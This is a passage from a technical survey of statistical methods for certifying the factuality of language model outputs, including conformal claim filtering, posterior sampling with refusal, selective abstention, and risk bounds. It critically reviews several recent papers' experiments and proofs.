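The methods above filter a solution after it is complete. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead stops the model when the solution so far becomes too risky. A small neural network estimates the risk, and each step adds a fixed penalty so that the total keeps rising. At a 90% target, the method kept between 25% and 35% of the steps on three datasets, with coverage between 90% and 92%. A version of Mohri and Hashimoto's method reached only 62% coverage on MATH. Wang and colleagues set the penalty using the calibration data, so strictly speaking their score was not fixed in advance.

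Wang and colleagues also had models reconsider their answers after filtering, and the results conflict with the completion test by Rubin-Toles and colleagues. When Llama-3.1-8B continued from GSM8K solutions that the graph method had pruned, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers but made 70% of its right ones wrong. With the stopping method, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and made 16% of its right ones wrong. The models were much smaller than GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues appear to have taken their reference answers from further model reasoning, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a pruned solution is evidently not always a good starting point.

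*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that replaces faulty steps in scientific solutions instead of stopping. For each statement, fixed rules check for known errors such as violations of conservation laws, a language model assesses the reasoning, and a third check compares the text with equations and images. If the highest of the three weighted risk scores exceeds a threshold, the system discards the statement and writes a new continuation from the statements it has accepted. In a problem about an object on a slope, for example, it rejects the statement that the normal force does work. The system then selects a set of claims from a deducibility graph, as in the earlier work. An agent whose steps are actions could not always replace faulty steps this way, because some actions can't be undone.

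On PhyX, a benchmark of physics problems with images, the system answered 50.1% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4 and 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1. It scored 91.7% on scientific validity, which measures whether the reasoning follows scientific principles, while GPT-4 scored 76.8%. At 90% factuality, the system kept 80% of the claims, while claim-by-claim filtering kept 65%. Each problem took an average of 2.16 attempts, 16.36 checks and 53 seconds. On MATH, the system's accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 71.2% for DeepSeek-R1.

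There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Three partial versions of the system scored higher on PhyX than the complete one, the best of them reaching 53.1%, and the introduction gives GPT-4's score as 43.5% instead of 45.8%. Several passages, including an account of a failed attempt to draw graphs for biographies, repeat Rubin-Toles and colleagues almost word for word, so it is hard to tell which experiments Mo and colleagues ran themselves.

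Their coverage theorem assumes that the examples are exchangeable and that the graph is a deterministic function of the question and the answer. Under these assumptions, the examples remain exchangeable when a graph is added to each, so the usual proof applies. The second assumption is stricter than necessary, since independent random variation in the graphs would also leave the examples exchangeable. It matters more that the calibration solutions go through the same cycle of checking and rewriting as new ones, with the same rejection threshold. Otherwise the operator would calibrate the filter on a different kind of text from the text it is applied to.

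A further theorem states that everything before the first rejected statement is valid. Its proof counts a statement as valid because the checks accepted it, which assumes that the checks are never wrong. But the paper's figures show an error rate of 2% even among statements with the highest deducibility scores.

A stronger guarantee is possible in mathematics when someone can write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A computer then checks every inference, and a proof that passes establishes the formal statement without an error rate or a calibration set. People still must check that the formal statement matches the original question, and most questions about history, medicine or law have no formal version.

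## How much useful text survives?

A filter that deletes every claim meets any target error rate, because an empty answer counts as correct under the theorem. A high factuality rate may therefore mean that the filter separated true claims from false ones, or only that it left very little text.

### Errors among the answers that remain

An empty answer can't contain a false claim, so all the errors fall on the others:

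P(false claim | answer is not empty) = P(false claim) / P(answer is not empty).

Empty outputs contain no false claims, so they count as correct. If the overall error rate is 10% and the filter empties half of the outputs, the error rate among the rest is 20%. If it empties 80%, that rate is 50%. If it empties 90%, it meets its 10% target even if every remaining answer contains a false claim.

Chen and colleagues propose several measures that show this. Four answers, each originally containing four true claims and one false claim, illustrate how the measures differ.

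| Filtered answer | True claims kept | False claims kept | Enough to answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 0 | No |
| C | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | No |

Three of the four outputs contain no false claim, so the usual factuality rate is 75%. The non-empty rate is also 75%, but factuality among the non-empty outputs is two in three. Retention is 50%, since 10 of the 20 claims survive. Keeping false claims raises retention, so a perfect filter would score 80% here and a filter that did nothing would score 100%. Power avoids this problem because it is the average share of true claims kept, which is 56% here.

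None of these measures shows whether the remaining text answers the question. A filtered reply about a treaty may keep the names of the countries that signed it but lose the date the user asked for. Sufficient correctness is the share of outputs with enough correct information to work out the answer, which is two in four here. If the original answer lacked that information, the filter did not remove it, so Chen and colleagues also calculate a conditional version that leaves such questions out. If three of the four original answers were sufficient, conditional sufficient correctness is two in three. Chen and colleagues find that the conditional figure is consistently higher than the plain one and take this as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content, but it would be higher for a bad filter too, because it has the same numerator and a smaller denominator.

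### The ranking decides what survives

Since the guarantee holds for any scoring rule, a filter's usefulness depends on how well the scorer ranks true claims above false ones, across answers as well as within each one. Suppose one answer has true claims at 0.9 and 0.8 and a false one at 0.7, while another has true claims at 0.6 and 0.5 and a false one at 0.3. Each answer's claims are ranked correctly, but keeping only claims that score above 0.7 removes every claim from the second answer. Thresholds that vary with the prompt can partly correct for this.

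Filtering removes the most text when the scorer gives false claims high scores. If 15% of calibration answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score, a filter with α = 0.1 has to delete everything, however well the scorer handles the other 85%. At α = 0.2, the same filter might keep most of the text. Retention can therefore drop suddenly as α decreases.

### Answers written from retrieved documents

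Chen and colleagues studied these effects in retrieval-augmented generation, where the model receives relevant documents along with the question. They paired 601 people from FActScore with their Wikipedia pages, 1,050 MATH problems with background notes written by GPT-5-nano, and 1,000 questions from Natural Questions with passages that contain the answers. The model always had enough material to answer, whereas a real search sometimes fetches the wrong document. An empty output was therefore a failure of the system rather than a result of missing information.

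GPT-5-nano split the answers, merged the surviving claims and judged them. On a sample of 200 claims, it agreed with one graduate student 76.5% of the time and with another 77%. The two students agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the labels are fairly noisy.

At strict targets, the filter kept few of the true claims with any of the scorers, even with the right document, and vacuous outputs made the results much less useful. The documents did improve the answers before filtering. For biographies of little-known people, the small open model Qwen3-4B, given the Wikipedia page, produced sufficient answers about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. A filter can't improve answers in this way because it only removes text.

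Much of the study concerns the scorer. A language model rated the claims better when it could see the documents, when it gave a number instead of a yes or no, and when the system averaged several ratings. Asking it to reason step by step or to highlight evidence did not consistently help.

Larger scorers were not reliably better either. Chen and colleagues compared 13 open models with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Larger Llama models kept more true claims, but size made no systematic difference among the SmolLM2 models, and larger Qwen3 models sometimes did worse. At α = 0.05, Qwen3-0.6B preserved as many sufficient answers as the 32-billion-parameter version on all three datasets. This may be because the larger models give top scores to more of their errors, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

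Among the scorers that worked well, an entailment model needed the least compute. It is a small network, with 184 million parameters, trained to classify whether one text supports another. It matched or beat the language models on biographies. On MATH, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer outputs empty, probably because the background notes seldom contain the steps of a calculation.

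According to the paper, the entailment model needs less than a hundredth of the computation. But by the paper's own estimates, gpt-oss-20b needs only about 29 times as much computation as the entailment model, and Qwen3-8B about 67 times as much. The factor exceeds 100 only for DeepSeek-R1, which is not among the 13 models. Averaging several ratings per claim would widen the gap. The entailment model also had access to the same reference text that the judge used to label the claims, an advantage it would often lack in practice.

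### Learning a better combination of scores

Cherian and colleagues try to keep more text by combining several weak scores. They use the frequency score, the model's own rating of each claim, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked for a one-letter verdict. The combined score is a weighted sum, and they choose the weights θ to maximize

the number of held-out claims with score p_θ ≥ τ̂(θ),

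where τ̂ is the threshold that calibration produces with those weights. This maximizes retention directly, whereas ordinary training would reward the score for predicting each label.

The usual way to find such weights is gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps in the direction that improves the result. A count of surviving claims jumps from one whole number to the next, so Cherian and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can use. The threshold also changes with the weights. It comes from a quantile regression, which passes through a few of the calibration points, and a small change in the weights normally doesn't change which points those are. The threshold's rate of change then follows from the rates at which those points' scores change. Cherian and colleagues call this procedure conditional boosting, because it optimizes the weights with the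 conditional calibration method already in place. In a simulation, an older method that optimized only for the marginal guarantee sometimes gave narrower prediction intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor on the hardest cases.

The boosting experiments used medical questions from four collections, on topics ranging from general health searches to medication. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Physicians wrote the references for one set of 201 questions, but a language model wrote many of the others. A true claim counted as an error if the reference omitted it, which must have raised the thresholds.

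At α = 0.1, boosting raised the mean share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, averaged over 100 random splits with 2,354 calibration questions and 500 test questions each. The 24% comes from the frequency score alone, so part of the gain may come from adding three more scores rather than from optimizing the weights. Boosting also needs its own labeled questions, and Cherian and colleagues set aside 1,421 for choosing the weights and for the adjustable error level described next.

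### A different probability for each answer

Their other remedy is to let the probability of correctness vary between answers instead of fixing it at 90%. The operator chooses how much text to keep, in this case at least 70% of the claims, and the method calculates the probability of correctness it can support for each answer at that length.

To do this, Cherian and colleagues first run the filter on held-out questions at many error rates α. For each question, they record the smallest α such that at least 70% of the claims survive at that rate and at every higher one. They then fit a regression that predicts this α from features such as the length of the prompt and the answer. The regression predicts the 85th percentile rather than the average, so that most questions keep at least 70% of their claims. Finally, they calibrate the filter on separate data, using each question's predicted α instead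 of a fixed one.

An issued probability is only useful if it is accurate. The method guarantees that, for every range I of issued probabilities and every group G of prompts chosen in advance,

P(the filtered answer is correct | issued probability in I, prompt in G) = the average issued probability in that range and group.

For example, among answers issued with a 70% to 80% probability of containing no false claim, 70% to 80% contain none. As before, this holds on average over calibration sets. It also depends on including the probability ranges as features in the regression. With only a constant feature, the issued probabilities would match the true ones on average but could otherwise be unrelated to them.

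On the medical questions, the issued probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and roughly matched the observed rates. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. The probabilities went no lower than 50% partly because Cherian and colleagues capped α at 0.5 to avoid guarantees too weak to be useful, so answers that needed a higher α lost more text instead. On biographies, where the scores were worse, the guaranteed probability of no false claims rarely exceeded 50%.

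### What a 63% guarantee is worth to a patient

One of the medical questions was "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that doctors typically recommend the vaccine for adults aged 50 and older, that it takes two doses two to six months apart, that it is currently recommended once in a lifetime, and that it is best to ask a healthcare provider. At a fixed level of 90%, the original method deleted almost all of this answer, while the adjustable method kept almost all of it and gave a probability of 63%.

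A patient who reads the second version has up to a 37% chance of seeing at least one false claim, with no sign of which one it is. A wrong interval between the doses would matter much more than a wrong remark about consulting a doctor, but both count equally in the guarantee. The 63% is also an average over questions with similar features, so it is not specific to shingles vaccines.

I would be a mistake to conclude that the number is useless.

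When a filter keeps nearly everything, it hardly edits the text, and the guarantee becomes a calibrated estimate of whether the original answer was right. The patient can compare an estimate of 63% with the 85% attached to another answer and decide which to check with a pharmacist, and a clinic could send low-scoring answers to a nurse. But 63% is too low for someone who intends to act on the answer without checking it.

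### Sampling complete answers instead of deleting claims

Deleting a claim can also leave later claims that depend on it without support, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* showed for mathematics. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) keep answers whole and instead change which answers the model gives.

One method samples several complete answers to a prompt and scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims are correct. It multiplies these scores to get a score for the whole answer, then picks at random among the answers that score at least τ. The resulting distribution is the model's original distribution conditioned on a score of at least τ, which statisticians call a posterior.

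On hard prompts, perhaps no answer passes. The method therefore adds an explicit refusal, which always passes and has a fixed weight β. If a is the share of sampled answers that pass, then

P(refusal) = β / (β + (1−β)a).

Emmenegger and colleagues use β = 0.1 and sample 20 answers per prompt. The system refuses more often when fewer answers score high enough to pass: 10% of the time when all 20 pass, 18% when ten pass, 53% when two pass, and always when none do.

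To calibrate τ, they work out for each calibration prompt the chance that the system would return a flawed answer:

H(τ) = (1−β)b / (β + (1−β)a),

where b is the share of sampled answers that pass and contain a false claim. A stricter threshold can make this worse. If eight of 20 answers pass and two of them are flawed, H is about 20%. If a higher τ removes four of the correct answers and neither of the flawed ones, H rises to 32%. The method therefore replaces H(τ) with its largest value at τ or any higher threshold, written H̄(τ), and chooses the smallest τ for which

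(H̄₁(τ) + … + H̄ₙ(τ) + 1) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new prompt. The probability that the system returns an answer with a false claim is then at most α. This guarantee is exact when the system chooses among a fixed number of sampled answers, as in the experiments, and approximate for other ways of sampling.

In the experiments, Llama-3.3-70B generated 20 responses to each of 682 biography prompts and 500 MATH problems, with GPT-4o as the scorer and GPT-5.4 as the judge.

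Each split held out 50 prompts for testing, which left 632 biography prompts for calibration. Calibration required labels for 20 texts per prompt, or 12,640 in total, whereas the original filter needs one per prompt. The baseline was a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter that treats each sentence as a claim. Both methods met their targets.

On MATH, the filter left very many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above, meaning they no longer reached the correct final answer. Posterior sampling declined less, and when it did give a solution, the solution was more likely to be complete at stricter targets.

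GPT-5.4 rated the biographies from 1 to 5 for completeness, fluency and helpfulness, with mixed results. Non-empty outputs from posterior sampling contained more claims than the filter's and lost less quality as the target rose. With refusals included, posterior sampling had a lower average rating than the filter, because GPT-5.4 rated heavily cut biographies above admissions of ignorance. The study had no human raters, who may not share that preference.

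A slightly smaller share of its non-empty biographies was entirely factual. This is because, when two methods have the same overall error rate, the one that returns more empty answers has errors in a larger share of its non-empty ones.

### Scores from the model that wrote the answer

A better score can reduce the number of empty answers, as research on models that describe images shows. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied conformal filtering to such descriptions under the name ConfLVLM. They used 400 photographs for calibration and 100 for testing. GPT-4o labeled each claim as correct or as one of five kinds of error, such as an object that isn't there or a wrong color.

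Their best-known result is for LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Filtering reduced its error rate from 87.8% to 10.0% and removed 95.3% of its false claims. The abstract presents 87.8% as the error rate for claims, but the results section defines it as the share of whole descriptions that contain an error, which fits the guarantee better.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports results for a filter that used scores from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. The filter left 57% of the descriptions empty, and only about a third of the claims it deleted were false. If 10% of all descriptions contained an error and 43% were non-empty, about 23% of the non-empty ones contained an error.

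Atabuzzaman and colleagues replace CLIP with two scores from the describing model itself. One uses its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. It compares the average state in the last four layers with the average in the eight layers before them, on the theory that the two drift apart when the model invents something. The other asks the model whether a claim is true of the image and reads off the probabilities of the next word:

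score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The table shows how well each score ranks claims and how many descriptions end up empty. The ranking measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | CLIP: AUROC / empty | Hidden states: AUROC / empty | Yes-or-no question: AUROC / empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.63 / 57% | 0.56 / 64% | 0.82 / 25% |
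| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.52 / 65% | 0.58 / 65% | 0.76 / 23% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.52 / 51% | 0.49 / 73% | 0.72 / 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.51 / 42% | 0.53 / 61% | 0.74 / 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.52 / 30% | 0.57 / 43% | 0.70 / 0% |

Scores based on the hidden states were close to chance at telling true claims from false ones, for every model. Asking the model directly worked much better. Both scores were calibrated the same way, so the difference in how many descriptions end up empty comes from how each score ranks the claims.

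The comparison with CLIP is less direct because the guarantees differ. ConfLVLM limits the chance of any false claim, while *IntroConformal* limits the average share of false claims among those kept. Its calibration tests up to 20,000 thresholds, and correcting for this raises the nominal target of 10% to a guaranteed limit of 17%, which holds with 90% probability over calibration sets. For LLaVA-1.5, however, the two methods performed similarly on the stricter measure, with no false claim in 90% and 91% of descriptions, and *IntroConformal* left fewer than half as many descriptions empty.

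Atabuzzaman and colleagues list 41% accuracy for Woodpecker, a method that corrects descriptions without a statistical guarantee, and 90% for ConfLVLM. If empty descriptions don't count as accurate, ConfLVLM falls to 33% and *IntroConformal* to 66%. If Woodpecker never returns an empty description, it produced more non-empty, error-free descriptions than ConfLVLM did, and they were probably longer.

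A higher AUROC does not always mean fewer empty answers. When LLaVA-1.5 described birds, cars and dogs in detail, the yes-or-no score ranked claims better than CLIP (AUROC 0.77 against 0.66) but left more descriptions empty (78% against 61%). A few confident errors or the more cautious calibration could explain this.

Errors in the calibration labels also reduce how much text survives. Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly flipped some of the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5 and evaluated the results against the correct labels. Flipping 5% of the labels raised the share of empty descriptions from 25% to 53.5%, and flipping 15% raised it to 77%. The error rate stayed below the target throughout.

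## When is it better to withhold the whole answer?

When an answer makes only one claim, such as the dose of a drug, a filter can only keep all of it or none. Abstention, known more generally in machine learning as selective prediction, treats every answer this way. The system gives each answer a confidence score, returns those at or above a cut-off and withholds the rest. With a higher cut-off, the system returns fewer answers, and the operator hopes that a smaller share of them are wrong.

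### Two different error rates

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 of them and gets 40 wrong. There are two ways to state its error rate:

P(the system answers and is wrong) = 40/1,000 = 4%

P(the answer is wrong | the system answers) = 40/400 = 10%.

The second figure is the selective risk. The first counts every withheld answer as a success, much as conformal filtering counts empty outputs, so a system that never answers scores zero. Someone who has just received an answer needs the second figure. A guarantee of "at most 5% errors" could refer to either figure, and this system meets it only for the first.

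A model that is often wrong has to withhold a certain amount whatever method it uses. Let μ be its error rate when it answers everything, and p the share of questions it answers under a selective risk of at most α. Wrong answers make up at most αp of all questions among the answers given, and at most 1−p among those withheld. So μ ≤ αp + (1−p), which rearranges to

share withheld ≥ (μ−α)/(1−α).

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends checking this minimum share of withheld answers before any calibration. If the error rate is 24% and the target is 10%, the minimum is 15.6%, and only a score that ranks answers perfectly can reach it. On one set of factual questions, five small open models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so they would have had to withhold at least 78% of their answers.

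### Conformal risk control

The usual tool for limiting the first error rate is conformal risk control, a generalization of conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to losses of any size. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a setting λ that makes a system more cautious as it rises. Each calibration example i has a loss Lᵢ(λ), which is at most B and never increases with λ. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

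(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α,

and guarantees that the expected loss on a new example is at most α. As usual, the expectation covers both the calibration set and the new example.

The proof starts with a hypothetical setting, λ′, chosen using the average loss over all n+1 examples, including the new one. Exchangeability makes each example equally likely to be the new one, so the new example's expected loss at λ′ is at most α. In practice, the new example's loss is unknown, so the method uses the largest possible loss, B, instead. This makes the chosen setting at least as cautious as λ′. Since more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most α. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the correct label and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

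For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one or withholds. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the rule picks the lowest cut-off at which the system gives at most nine wrong answers. The rule allows nine wrong answers whether the system answers 95 questions or 12, so the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers given (the selective risk).

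### Scoring an answer by agreement

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this rule to Gemini Pro. The model first answers at temperature zero, which gives its most likely response, and then ten more times at a temperature of 0.9. The match count is frequency scoring for a whole answer, i.e. the number of extra responses that the model judges to be similar to the first. A cheaper version shows the model all ten at once and asks how many agree. The expected match count is then

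1·q(1) + 2·q(2) + … + 10·q(10),

where q(i) is the probability that the model gives to the reply "i". This score can take any value up to 10, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. As a baseline, they used the log-probability of the first response.

They also needed an automatic test of whether a response matched the reference answer. One candidate was recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. It made no mistakes on 100 short trivia answers, but it made 13 on 100 answers to scheduling puzzles, many of which were long. For the puzzles, they instead had the model rate the similarity from 0 to 10, and calibrated the rating needed for a match.

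The calibration starts from the same inequality as for a lenient judge:

true errors ≤ errors the test reports + false matches.

Raising the required rating never adds false matches, so conformal risk control applies. At a rating of 7, there were four mistakes in 100 hand-checked pairs, so the bound is (4+1)/101, just under 5%. The true error rate on the puzzles may therefore be up to 5 percentage points above the reported one, which is as large as the stricter of the two targets for the puzzles.

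The table shows results with the largest calibration sets. The last column is derived from the two before it and is not in the paper.

| Task and target | Score | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Withheld | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
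| Trivia, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | no answers |
| Trivia, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
| Trivia, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 14% |
| Trivia, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |

Every row meets its target, and agreement was clearly the better score on the puzzles. On trivia, filtering by the match count withheld every answer at the 10% target. This implies that for at least roughly a tenth of the questions, the model gave a wrong answer that it judged similar to all ten of its other responses.

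In the trivia results for the expected match count, tightening the target from 20% to 10% increased the share withheld from 12% to 65%, yet the selective risk, if anything, rose. The test set had only 200 questions, so about 70 answers remained and the difference may be noise.

### Why selective risk is harder to control

Selective risk can rise with the cut-off, because removing correct answers shrinks the denominator while the number of errors stays the same. Posterior sampling had the same problem. The proof of conformal risk control then fails at its last step, which requires that more caution never increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

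A loss without a denominator can express the goal of limiting selective risk to α. The loss is 1−α for a wrong answer given, −α for a correct answer given, and 0 for an answer withheld. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most zero. But withholding a correct answer raises the loss from −α to 0, so the loss is still not monotone.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also offer the repair that Emmenegger and colleagues used for posterior sampling, which replaces each loss with its highest value at that setting or any stricter one. This repair is useless here because some stricter cut-off would withhold each correct answer, so its loss becomes 0 everywhere and all the credit disappears. The average can never be negative, and the added B/(n+1) keeps it above zero, so the method withholds everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes an alternative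 that applies the repair to the average loss instead of to each example. This keeps the credit, but the rule compares the average directly with the target, without the finite-sample correction.

Recent work therefore replaces monotonicity with stability, a limit on how much any one example can affect the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves separately that monotone losses make the method stable and that stability makes it valid. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the second result to selective risk, adding a safety margin to cover any instability. Its guarantee holds for finite samples, on average over calibration sets, but only if the operator knows a valid margin or certifies one on independent data. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*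 (2026) has a lighter procedure whose guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set.

### A bound that can be checked by hand

Confidence bounds avoid the problem, because they estimate the selective risk at one cut-off and don't need to know how it behaves at others. Suppose an operator fixes the cut-off in advance, and at that cut-off the system answers 59 of the calibration questions, all correctly. If the true selective risk were 5% or more, the chance of this result would be at most

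0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85%.

The operator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below 5%. With 58 answers the figure is 5.1%, slightly too high. The requirement rises to 93 answers with one error and 124 with two. The general version is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the largest error rate that the observed number of errors does not rule out at the chosen confidence.

The 59 questions are ones the system answers. If it answers 40% of the questions it receives, the operator needs about 148 calibration questions in total, but doesn't have to label the answers the system withholds.

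*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses this bound and a simpler one by Hoeffding, which adds √(log(1/γ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate among n answers, where 1−γ is the confidence. For 59 answers without an error, Hoeffding's bound only shows that the risk is below 16%. Showing that it is below 5% would take 600 answers without an error. Both bounds require independent draws. The paper states the assumption as exchangeability, but its proof relies on independence.

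The same arithmetic casts doubt on some of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' other results. They tested rules intended to keep the first error rate below the target with 95% confidence. With a target of 10% and ten calibration questions, one of these rules withheld 0.4% of the puzzle answers. No valid bound allows this, because a system that gives wrong answers 10% of the time has a 35% chance of giving no wrong answers in ten questions.

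### The cost of searching for a cut-off

In practice, an operator searches the data for the lowest safe cut-off. Suppose the selective risk is just above 5% at each of 20 cut-offs. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. Cut-offs tested on the same data share many answers, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

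The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure probability δ by the number of cut-offs K. With 20 cut-offs, each test may fail only 0.25% of the time, and the number of error-free answers needed rises from 59 to 117. The theorem of Dong and Shinnou includes this correction and requires the cut-offs to be fixed in advance. Their printed algorithm instead tries every score in the calibration set as a cut-off and tests each at the full δ, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

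A second solution is to split the data, choosing the cut-off on development data and then certifying that single choice on fresh data, which needs no correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves one theorem for this method and another for the Bonferroni correction. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) splits the data in the same way for a system with two cut-offs, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. Each risk gets half of the permitted failure probability, so both limits hold together with 90% confidence. When the system used only confidence in the answer, it passed for three of five models.

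Kotte tests cut-offs in a fixed order, from the strictest downward, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ, because certifying any unsafe cut-off requires first passing the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. But the strictest cut-offs leave the fewest answers. Kotte starts with as few as 20, and at 90% confidence his Hoeffding bound on the error rate is 27% even if all 20 are correct. A search that starts there with a target below 27% therefore stops immediately.

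Kotte also tried a bound based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the risk is below α. After each answer, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + κ(α − r), where r is the loss on that answer and κ is the bet size. If the risk is α or more, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 1/δ is therefore evidence that the cut-off is safe. At targets up to 20%, this bound certified 80 configurations of model, task, score and target, compared with 51 for Hoeffding, out of 716 in the whole study. Kotte attributes the low numbers mainly to models whose error rates were far above the target.

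### Selective generation

Short factual answers rarely match a reference word for word. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts an answer as correct if it entails the reference. The paper uses a binomial bound to limit, at a chosen confidence level, the share of wrong answers among those the model gives. It calls this share the false discovery rate, which in this setting is the same as selective risk.

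An answer counts as correct here if it entails the reference, which is the reverse of conformal filtering, where the reference must entail the answer. "Tom Felton, who was born in 1950, plays Draco Malfoy" entails that Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy, so it would count as correct despite the wrong birth year. The rule therefore works better for answers of a few words than for long ones. The labels also did not always follow the definition strictly. One answer that gave a film's release date as 2008 is labeled correct, although it does not entail the reference date of December 25, 2008.

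To save on labeling, Lee and colleagues let an entailment model label additional answers. They correct for its mistakes much as prediction-powered inference does, but treat the two kinds of mistake separately:

true error rate = rate of rejections − rate of false rejections + rate of false acceptances,

where the rejections are the entailment model's. If it rejects 18 of 100 answers, of which 4 are in fact correct, and accepts 3 wrong ones, the true number of errors is 18 − 4 + 3 = 17. The unlabeled answers give an upper bound on the first term. The human labels give a lower bound on the second and, through a conformal threshold, an upper bound on the third.

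With a target error rate of at most 25% and 98% confidence, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of questions from Natural Questions, and 15.9% of those answers were wrong. Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, answered 32%, and 6.9% of those answers were wrong. With human labels alone, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75%, so the semi-automatic version answered almost as many questions with a quarter fewer human labels. When the target is out of reach, the method returns the lowest limit it can certify, which an operator should check before relying on the original target.

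*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) extends the approach to programs. Its bound adds the error rate under an estimated correctness test to an allowance for wrong programs that pass the test, just as the bound for a lenient judge adds α and ε. For ordinary questions, *COIN* (2025) also uses upper confidence bounds to limit selective risk.

### Choosing from a batch

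A hospital with 500 machine-written X-ray reports can look at all their scores before selecting which reports to trust. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) guarantees that the expected share of bad outputs among those selected is at most α. The share counts as zero if the method selects nothing.

They first train a scorer on part of the labeled data. Each new output j then gets a conformal p-value,

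pⱼ = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high as j) / (n+1),

where n is the size of the calibration set. A small p-value means that few bad outputs score this well. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control false discoveries, sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and selects the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

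Suppose there are ten new outputs, α is 0.2, and the five smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, with the rest above 0.2. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and so on. The fifth p-value is within its limit and no later one is, so the method selects five outputs. These include the third, although its p-value of 0.07 exceeds the limit of 0.06.

The guarantee's meaning depends on the batch size. In a batch of one, the share of bad outputs is 1 if the method selects a bad output and 0 otherwise, so the guarantee limits only the chance of selecting a bad one. This chance is the 4% in the opening example rather than the 10%. When the batch is large and the method selects many outputs, the two kinds of false discovery rate are nearly the same.

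On trivia questions, with α at 0.05, the method selected about half of the correct answers by LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none of those by the older OPT-13B. A few hundred labeled examples were enough. Gui and colleagues also tried accepting any answer that the model gave at least a 1−α probability of being true. This rule exceeded the target error rate and found fewer correct answers than their method did. For the X-ray reports, "correct" meant agreement with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 automatically extracted labels, so a report with two wrong findings could still count as correct.

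### A gate without truth labels

All these methods need someone to say which calibration answers are right. In September 2025, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, proposed a gate that they describe as label-free. It embeds n responses to the same question as vectors of length 1 and measures how closely each points in the same direction as the others:

e(i) = √(cos²θᵢ₁ + … + cos²θᵢₙ),

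where θᵢⱼ is the angle between responses i and j. The value is √n if all responses point the same way and 1 if response i has nothing in common with the rest. The atypicality score is 1 − e(i)/√n. A threshold calibrated on responses to earlier questions then accepts a new response with probability at least 1−α, if the batches of responses are exchangeable.

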